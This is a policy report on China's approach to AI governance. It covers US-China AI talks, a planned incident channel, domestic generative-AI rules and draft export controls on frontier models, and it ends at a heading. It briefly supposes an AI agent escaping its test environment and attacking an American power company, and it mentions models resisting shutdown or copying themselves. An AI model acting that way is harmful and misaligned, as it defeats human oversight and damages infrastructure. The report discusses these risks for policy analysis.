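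Who wrote each text could also explain much of what China has signed and declined to sign. The United States and its partners wrote the American-led declaration and the Seoul leaders' text, so by signing, China would have endorsed rules it had little part in writing. The military summits help to separate the two explanations. China signed in The Hague but not in Seoul, although the same two governments led both processes. The CCW is even better evidence, because China has a veto there and has been able to shape the text from the beginning. It used that position to propose a ban that would not cover any weapon an army would want.

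Under President Biden, the United States joined all six texts in the table, including the most specific ones. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has joined only the New Delhi Declaration. Its refusals give Beijing an excuse, because no government wants to restrain its armed forces or its companies while its main rival does not. But that excuse does not apply to 2024, when the United States accepted the work on thresholds and the military blueprint and China accepted neither.

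## China's AI dialogue with the United States

At the UN and the AI summits, China deals mostly with governments that have no frontier developers. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and most of the rest are in China, so a limit that both countries accepted would cover nearly every company that trains the most capable models. The two governments first held talks on AI in May 2024. By late November 2026 they had produced a written statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue known by two names, a plan for an emergency channel and an unwritten understanding on military AI.

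### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials from the two countries met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry official in charge of relations with North America, led the Chinese side. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions.

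The two governments issued no joint statement, and each published its own short account. The White House described an exchange on AI safety and risk management, and said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese account, Yang's delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. That August, the two sides discussed a second round, but it had not taken place when Biden left office.

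On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include the same statement, so each can hold the other to it. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China did so four months after suspending arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

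A false alarm in 1983 shows why the commitment to human control matters. Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. A machine with authority to retaliate might have acted on the warning. But the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still analyze the satellite data, estimate the size of the attack and recommend a response. A leader with ten minutes to decide and no other source of information would have little control in practice.

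The pledge probably didn't require China to give up much, because no government is known to want a machine to decide whether to launch its missiles. It is still the most specific commitment on AI that China has made to the United States.

### Trade officials take over

Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 was the first of three they held by November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks jointly to the May meeting and the September one in Washington. The May meeting probably produced little more than the intention to communicate better, since China dates the first talks on the subject under the current arrangement to September.

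Those talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The teams were meeting for the eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism. The ministry did not mention the earlier talks in Geneva, which were held through the foreign ministries.

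He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and far outranks Yang Tao, so China is more likely to carry out what he agrees to. But neither he nor Bessent regulates AI, and the published accounts of the New York talks do not mention the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which does.

The AI talks also now depend on the trade talks. The mechanism handles tariffs, farm goods and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) from VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Negotiators can trade a concession on AI for one on another issue, which may make agreement easier, but a dispute over tariffs can also stop the AI talks. Beijing has halted talks over a separate dispute before, suspending climate talks with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

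### One dialogue, two names

The White House published a list of the summit's results late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own account the next day. The right-hand column of the table combines Beijing's name for the dialogue with the summary that the Chinese magazine Caixin printed beside Gilad Abiri's op-ed *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?").

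| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Emergency contact | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
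| The term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, according to Reuters |

The U.S. and Chinese accounts of the dialogue agree on nearly everything except the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides would now use the term. Chinese officials have not adopted it. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and in November the official Chinese account of Xi's third meeting with Trump also used "artificial intelligence". Hong Kong's Phoenix Television kept "super intelligence" in quotation marks when it reported a speech by Bessent.

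China has practical reasons to keep its own term. All its regulations, standards and diplomatic texts refer to 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), and a dialogue on something else would have no clear connection to them. The Chinese term for superintelligence, 超级智能, also has a narrower meaning, closer to researchers' use of the word for AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Beijing would have blurred the difference between a chatbot and a system that might escape human control if it had accepted the American usage.

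The difference in wording would matter more if the two governments agreed on a limit. A promise never to let "super intelligence" launch an attack would cover today's software if the term means AI in general, but almost nothing if it means machines that do not exist yet. A government that wanted to evade the promise could choose the second reading. The dialogue's current tasks are vague enough that each side can use its own term without trouble.

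### What happened in November

Little public information is available about the next exchange. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the "competent department" (主管部门), according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) ("When Will the China-US AI Dialogue Mechanism First Meet? Foreign Ministry Responds"). Her answer suggests that the Foreign Ministry, which led in Geneva, no longer runs the talks.

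Bessent was more forthcoming on 10 November at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. In Phoenix Television's account, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to Focus on 'Super Intelligence' in Talks with China during Shenzhen APEC Meetings"), Xie called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, but only Bessent discussed testing.

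Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He had made the same demand of all countries in Shanghai in July. The readout does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods.

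*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) ("China-US AI Dialogue Gets Under Way"), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for the 27th and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. It also named He Lifeng and Bessent as the chairs of the September round. But it cited no source for the date, and by early December neither government was known to have announced that the meeting had taken place, who attended or what it decided. The meeting may have taken place without an announcement, or the two sides may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised.

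Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments had agreed to establish the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported him as saying that they were still setting it up. Neither government was known to have named the offices at each end or reported a test message.

If the exchange on testing takes place, it could matter more than the channel. Testers from the two countries could compare how they check whether a model helps with weapons or resists being shut down, and might learn that they measure different things. China offered mutual recognition of safety assessments in 2025 but dropped the offer in 2026, and the United States has since revived the subject, at least publicly. China would have to send people from CAC or its evaluation laboratories, since trade negotiators could not conduct the exchange.

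### Bessent's claim about military decisions

On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
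- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version is much broader than the others. Choosing to attack a single tank is a military decision but not a major military operation, so under the second and third versions an army could let drones make that choice with full autonomy as long as an officer had approved the offensive. An air defense system that fires at incoming missiles within seconds is another hard case, because the only human involvement is usually switching it on.

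"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement. An officer who approves 50 targets an hour from a software-generated list is involved in each decision but may have little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

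According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's readout neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. The closest it comes to the agreement is Xi's sentence about human control, but that sentence covers all AI, does not mention the military, and gives Xi's view of what should happen without recording that Trump agreed.

Most likely, Xi repeated his usual position and the American side took it as agreement on a military rule that Trump also favored. The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to define terms. Bessent's account is still plausible because it is close to what China's delegate told the military AI summit in Spain in February, though China did not sign that summit's text.

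TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do in them. Until they do, Beijing could keep any current military AI program without breaking the understanding.

### How an incident channel works

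Journalists compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up the original in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, as a teletype line. Its designers preferred written messages because these could be translated carefully and gave leaders time to think before answering. The AI channel could be as simple as a phone number and an email address on each side, as long as somebody with authority reads the messages.

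Suppose an AI agent being tested by a Chinese company escapes its test environment and starts breaking into the computers of an electricity company in Ohio. American investigators trace the attack to servers in China but cannot easily tell whether a criminal, the Chinese military or a runaway program is behind it. If they suspect the military, the United States may retaliate.

If a working channel exists, the company tells a Chinese regulator, which decides the event is serious enough to report. A Chinese official sends a message that describes the agent, lists the servers it is using and promises to shut them down. An American official passes the list to the electricity company, whose engineers block those servers and check whether the attacks stop. If they do, Washington has some reason to believe the attack was an accident.

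Almost every step could fail. The company may not notice the incident, or may hide it to protect its reputation. Beijing may hesitate to admit a failure to a rival that could use the admission to justify new export controls, and Washington would have the same worry if the agent were American. The message proves little by itself, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Switching off the servers would be better evidence, though an attacker that already had what it wanted could do that too.

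A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak with his counterpart on such a line.

The two governments have not publicly settled what the channel is for. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. United Daily News, however, describes a channel for "major sudden incidents" (重大突發事件), which could include a factory accident. According to Berkowitz, it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents specified in advance which accidents countries must report and what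 information they must provide.

If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, retrains it and uses it to attack an American bank, the Chinese developer may never learn of it. Beijing could neither warn Washington about the attack nor stop it. At most, the channel would let American officials ask the developer's engineers how the model behaves.

In Caixin, the legal scholar Abiri argues that even a perfect notification system can't stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, because it helps only after something has gone wrong. In his view, the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but an American idea that is now official policy stands in the way. Caixin published the article as his personal view, but its appearance in a leading Chinese magazine shows that the topic can be discussed in China.

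CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) gives the more favorable view. The summit brought no breakthrough, but analysts cited in the article thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would be the better route if the runaway system were a weapon. If officials use the channel for small incidents first, they will learn who answers and whether the information they receive is accurate. Inspectors would one day need the same kind of trust.

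### The outcomes against the four tests

The table leaves out Geneva, which produced no commitment, and the exchange on testing, which Bessent only expects.

| Outcome | Activity or capability | Threshold | Way to check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Zero: a human always controls it | None | None |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | None; it discusses AI in general | None | None | None |
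| Incident channel, September 2026 | Reporting incidents, which nobody has defined | None published | None; each side reports on itself | None |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | "Major" military actions, in Bessent's account | A human must be "involved" | None | None |

The nuclear statement is the only outcome that passes the first two tests. Nobody can verify it, because no government will show a rival the software in its nuclear command system. The two leaders rely on the fact that breaking the promise would endanger whoever broke it. The statement also concerns military use of AI, so it does not limit the size of the models companies can train.

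The dialogue and the channel are meant for talking, so it would be unfair to fault them for not setting limits. They count as evidence of openness only if they lead to limits. The military understanding could become a limit if the two governments wrote it down, defined "major" and specified what a human must do, but compliance would be as hard to check as compliance with the nuclear statement.

### Beijing's terms

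Chinese officials cite respect, fairness and reciprocity in almost every offer of cooperation with Washington. Guo did so on 28 September when he told reporters that China was willing to keep talking through the AI dialogue. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026) ("China to Keep Communicating with US through AI Intergovernmental Dialogue and Other Channels"), he described the talks as part of building a stable relationship on those principles. The principles give Beijing a reason to refuse any demand that applies to only one side, such as American testing of Chinese models without Chinese testing of American ones. They are too general to show what China would accept in return.

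On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict remote access to certain advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. After the summit, Bessent defended the controls, saying the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

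Beijing did not make lifting the controls a condition for talking. Xi met Trump and greeted him at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes this as an attempt to stop the chip dispute from getting worse. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States, though only for two months. This restraint is good evidence that China wants a stable relationship, but weaker evidence that it values the AI talks in particular, because tariffs and the truce were also at stake.

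The chip export controls would matter more in negotiations over a limit on AI development. China would be promising to restrain laboratories that the United States was already restraining by withholding chips, so it could reasonably ask for relief in exchange. The United States could answer that withholding chips is the one restraint it can apply without trusting China.

The two governments also disagree about where rules should come from. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for "globally-applicable rules and standards" on AI. Wang went further than Xi had in his July speech and returned to the standards Xi had wanted in April 2025. Guo had also stressed the central role of the UN. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took nearly the opposite position after the September summit, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as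 Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any globalist regulation of the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it".

Skeptics can therefore argue that Wang risked nothing by calling for global rules, because he knew the United States would refuse them and he could take credit in countries that want them. Rules can also be "applicable" to every country and still be voluntary. Beijing could rebut the skeptics by proposing a specific limit to Washington alone, which would not require any other government's agreement. Published accounts of the talks contain no such proposal from either side, and Kratsios's position gives China little reason to expect the United States to accept one.

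The next steps in the AI dialogue may depend on the timing of trade talks and tariffs. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on Chinese goods, and China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires. If Bessent described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, the two governments could publish the same sentence on military AI in Miami, as they did on nuclear weapons when Biden and Xi met in Lima.

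## What China's own AI rules require of developers

China's domestic AI rules are a good test of how far Beijing is willing to limit Chinese developers, because it can impose them without Washington's agreement. China already has more binding AI rules than most countries, starting with those on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes in early 2023. The rules that matter most for frontier developers are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which CAC and six other regulators issued on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

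### Who has to register

The measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption.

Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" must pass a security assessment and register with CAC. In practice this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. A company whose product runs on another developer's registered model can use a lighter procedure with its provincial cyberspace office. By the end of 2024, CAC had registered 302 services, and provincial offices had recorded another 105 products under the lighter procedure.

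The duty to register depends on a service's influence over the public, not on what the model can do. A developer has to register a weak chatbot that anyone can use, but not a much more capable model that only its own engineers use.

### One model from training to release

A company in China that wants to train a large model and offer it as a chatbot needs no permit to start training, however many chips it uses.

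Rules from the Ministry of Science and Technology and other departments, in force since December 2023, require organizations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics review committee. Outside experts must also check the committee's conclusion on listed high-risk projects, which include algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. These are the only binding rules that clearly apply to research before release, but their list does not include weapons knowledge or set a capability threshold.

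The company next checks its training data. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a 2023 TC260 draft would have required developers to blacklist any source with more than 5 percent illegal or inappropriate content. The final version, a technical document from February 2024, kept the 5 percent limit and, as SESEC explains, set the standard for the security assessment in Article 17. The table lists the document's main tests.

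| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by staff | At least 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
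| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops developers from building a chatbot that refuses every question about China. Its questions must cover subjects such as the political system, history and culture, so the model has to discuss them while staying within the censorship rules.

A non-mandatory national standard from SAMR and SAC, the standards authorities, replaced the 2024 document in November 2025. The compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions reports that it keeps the 5 percent limit, the minimum of 2,000 test questions and a list of 31 risks. The risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

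The company sends its assessment report, blocked keywords and test questions to the provincial cyberspace office. Officials there test the model themselves and pass the application to CAC for a second review. If CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch it. If the chatbot later produces illegal content, the company must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by retraining the model or taking similar steps, and report to the authorities.

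The company could complete all these steps without anyone checking whether the model helps a user make a nerve agent or tries to avoid being shut down. The pass marks would also be too lenient for such dangers. If a model gives an unacceptable answer one time in ten, a user who asks ten questions has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one. A censor can tolerate that because the company can delete a bad answer about history and apologize, but nobody can take back working instructions for a weapon.

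### Rules added since 2025

Labeling rules from CAC and three other bodies took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. Companies must put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find one. The rules help people recognize fakes but don't restrict the models or their training.

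The AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 sets no limits for developers. It commits the state to improving ethical norms and risk monitoring, and to supporting research, training data and the growth of computing power.

CAC's rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft required providers to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also required a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. Because these thresholds are based on user numbers, a companion app could cross them with a model several years behind the frontier.

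For AI agents, the identity codes and the appendix to TC260's framework are voluntary. A public chatbot that can also act as an agent must still register under the 2023 measures, whose tests focus more on its answers than its actions.

Emergency rules are also general. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, within four hours in most cases and within one hour for operators of critical infrastructure. If a runaway AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report the damage, but the agent's developer would have no clear duty to report the loss of control before damage occurred.

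By early December 2026 China had no known published rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in early November the state planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. An agency official said the government intended to build security measures into the development process, which would be a change from checking finished services.

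| Rule | Weapons knowledge | Loss of control | Training compute | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures and their tests | Only as terrorist or other illegal content | No | No | Exempt |
| Ethics review | Not listed | Possibly, for autonomous systems in risky settings | No | Covered |
| Labeling rules | No | No | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI article | No | General monitoring by the state | Promoted | No duty |
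| Human-like services | No | No; aimed at emotional dependence | No | No |

### The general AI law

A general AI law would be the natural place for a limit on frontier AI, since it could give CAC powers that the agency's own rules cannot. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI.

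In August 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would have required developers to get a government permit to develop or offer any AI on a "negative list" of high-risk systems. If the list had included models above a certain size, China would have had a licensing system for training. The government has not adopted the idea. It has instead added narrow rules when particular products caused trouble. This lets regulators move quickly, but the rules don't cover dangers that no product on the market has yet caused.

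### Penalties and known cases

The 2023 measures have few penalties of their own, so authorities punish violations under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The April draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version dropped them. The amended Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases for companies that fail to stop prohibited content.

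Most known enforcement cases involve small companies and familiar offenses. In 2024 a district cyberspace office in Chongqing warned a local company for offering ChatGPT to the public without an assessment or registration, and ordered it to stop. In June 2025 CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, many of them for uses such as making fake nude images. That September a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat to prison, one of them for four years, for producing obscene material. They appealed.

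The most expensive intervention was over ownership. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent startup that had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a security review led by the planning agency led to the deal being reversed. No Chinese authority is known to have punished a developer because its model contained dangerous knowledge or escaped control, and no rule requires developers to prevent either.

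### Is China stricter than the United States?

China regulates models more strictly before release than the United States does in one respect: a Chinese company needs the government's approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and CAC can refuse. No general American federal law requires this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the state does not approve models. The federal government can still intervene in other ways. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked the American company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models. The department later lifted the restrictions.

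The Chinese checks mostly target political content, and CSET notes that some of the listed risks are specific to the tightly censored Chinese internet. But the registration system could also be used to check for other risks. CAC already has the authority to hold back a public service and a staff that reviews applications. It could add questions about pathogens or malicious code by revising a recommended standard, without a new law.

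Those questions would be harder to write than political ones. An official can quickly tell whether an answer about the Party is acceptable, but judging a laboratory protocol takes a biologist, and finding out what a model can do takes days of skilled prompting. A test at registration would also come too late for some dangers, because the developer has already trained the model and may be using it internally. California, the American state that regulates frontier AI most directly, covers that gap a little better by requiring developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. China has more power to stop a release, but California's requirements are closer to what safety researchers care about.

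### Reported limits on open-weight models

The 2023 measures regulate services, and a developer can publish an open-weight model without running one. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the government was considering restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, and that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings on the subject with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* quotes the report's main passages. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, who said the scope was undecided and the restrictions might apply only to future models. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* adds that officials suggested treating the theft or leak of AI systems as an offense under national security law.

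The government confirmed part of this on 16 October, when the ministries of commerce and science published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. In a statement that the technology site ITHome printed in full, the Commerce Ministry said it had consulted major companies beforehand, which fits the Reuters account. It did not confirm the proposal on theft.

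Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a license, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) ("Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue, Part One"). The ban would cover tools that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. It would also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The license requirement would apply to the weights, source code and architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists:

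- training with at least 10^26 computing operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk estimates that no released Chinese model had met the computing condition by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because ranking bodies disagree and the draft lets the ranking cover anything from overall performance to how often customers call the model.

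The effect on a restricted model would depend on how it leaves China.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | No license |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | License, which may be automatic |
| A foreign customer installs it on its own servers | License |
| The developer publishes the weights | License, which may be automatic; no control once the model is public |

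None of the bans or licenses was in force by early December, and no final version was known after public comments closed on 15 November. Since 16 October, however, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registering an export is different from getting a license. The registration requirement has not stopped open releases so far. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Smoothly Registered and Completed Open-Source Release and Overseas Licensing") relays a 22 October statement from an account run by the state broadcaster that both developers had registered and gone ahead.

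### Safety or protecting technology?

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as a main motive for the proposed export controls. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson cited the danger of malicious code in the hands of non-state groups and the need to keep AI under human control. Chinese analysts quoted in another Global Times report, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), also cited preventing the outflow of core technologies. ChinaTalk reads the entries on frontier models and chips as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on cyberattacks and training data as mainly protecting the state.

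The draft's details support that division. The top-ten condition depends on how Chinese models rank against foreign ones, not on how dangerous they are. A Chinese model that could find software vulnerabilities might fall out of the top ten if foreign companies overtook it, and it would then need no license on that ground, though it would be just as dangerous as before. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, and to make exports easier for WAICO members when they need technology for capacity building. The draft treats solar panel technology in much the same way as AI models, although solar panels pose no risk of loss of control.

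The draft gives developers who publish model weights one of the easiest regulatory routes and drops all controls afterwards. A government worried mainly about misuse would scrutinize publication most closely, because it cannot be undone. ChinaTalk points out that the draft's approach gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rules are final.

The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code tools is a better candidate for a safety rule. It names a capability and sets technical thresholds, and existing law on technology exports provides penalties. Compliance checks are weaker, because exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If the ministries adopt the ban, it would come closer to a binding limit than any other Chinese text on advanced AI. But it would only limit transfers abroad. A company could still build such a tool and use it inside China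 without breaking this rule, although using it to attack someone would be a crime. That is enough for a government that wants to stop cyberweapons from spreading to foreigners, but it would not reassure a foreign government worried about what Chinese laboratories are building.

Companies had begun to change their releases before any ban took effect. Ding and Anderson report that by mid-November Alibaba had released its newest Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. They plausibly connect these steps to the draft, but the companies also had other reasons. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in April, which Transpacifica attributes to business strategy. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm, and security researchers had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's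 model against organizations in 14 countries.

Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. The registration duty gives officials a new record of who plans to send what abroad, which a later rule on dangerous releases could use. So far the state has asked developers to report releases and has left them to decide what to remove from a model beforehand.

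## Beijing's response to calls to slow down or ban superintelligence

The export rules that China drafted in October 2026 would restrict what its AI companies send abroad but not what they build at home. Over the previous year, scientists, former heads of state and, most recently, the heads of American AI companies had called for limits on development itself. Some wanted a ban on superintelligence, in the narrower sense that researchers use. No Chinese official appears to have accepted or rejected any of these proposals outright. Officials have mostly commented on who was making the proposals and who should decide.

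### What the proposals ask for

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, research and advocacy organizations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Xiaomeng Lu, writing in DigiChina's forum, describes it as urging the UN to set binding thresholds for AI development. Its signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, such as copying itself without permission, and on how to enforce these limits. By early December 2026, governments had apparently not begun negotiating such an agreement.

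China had already accepted a red line of this kind in 2021, when it joined the other members of UNESCO in adopting a recommendation that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Because the recommendation is voluntary, China could endorse it without having to change its practices, and Chinese police still run one of the world's densest camera networks.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't include criteria for recognizing a system that is on its way to superintelligence, so a regulator could not apply it to a particular training run.

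In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading labs asked Washington to help pace the AI race, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow frontier development enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, his plan called for independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

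The Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted Washington to keep China behind by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but he wrote in the same text that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

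In November, US Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence after Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition"

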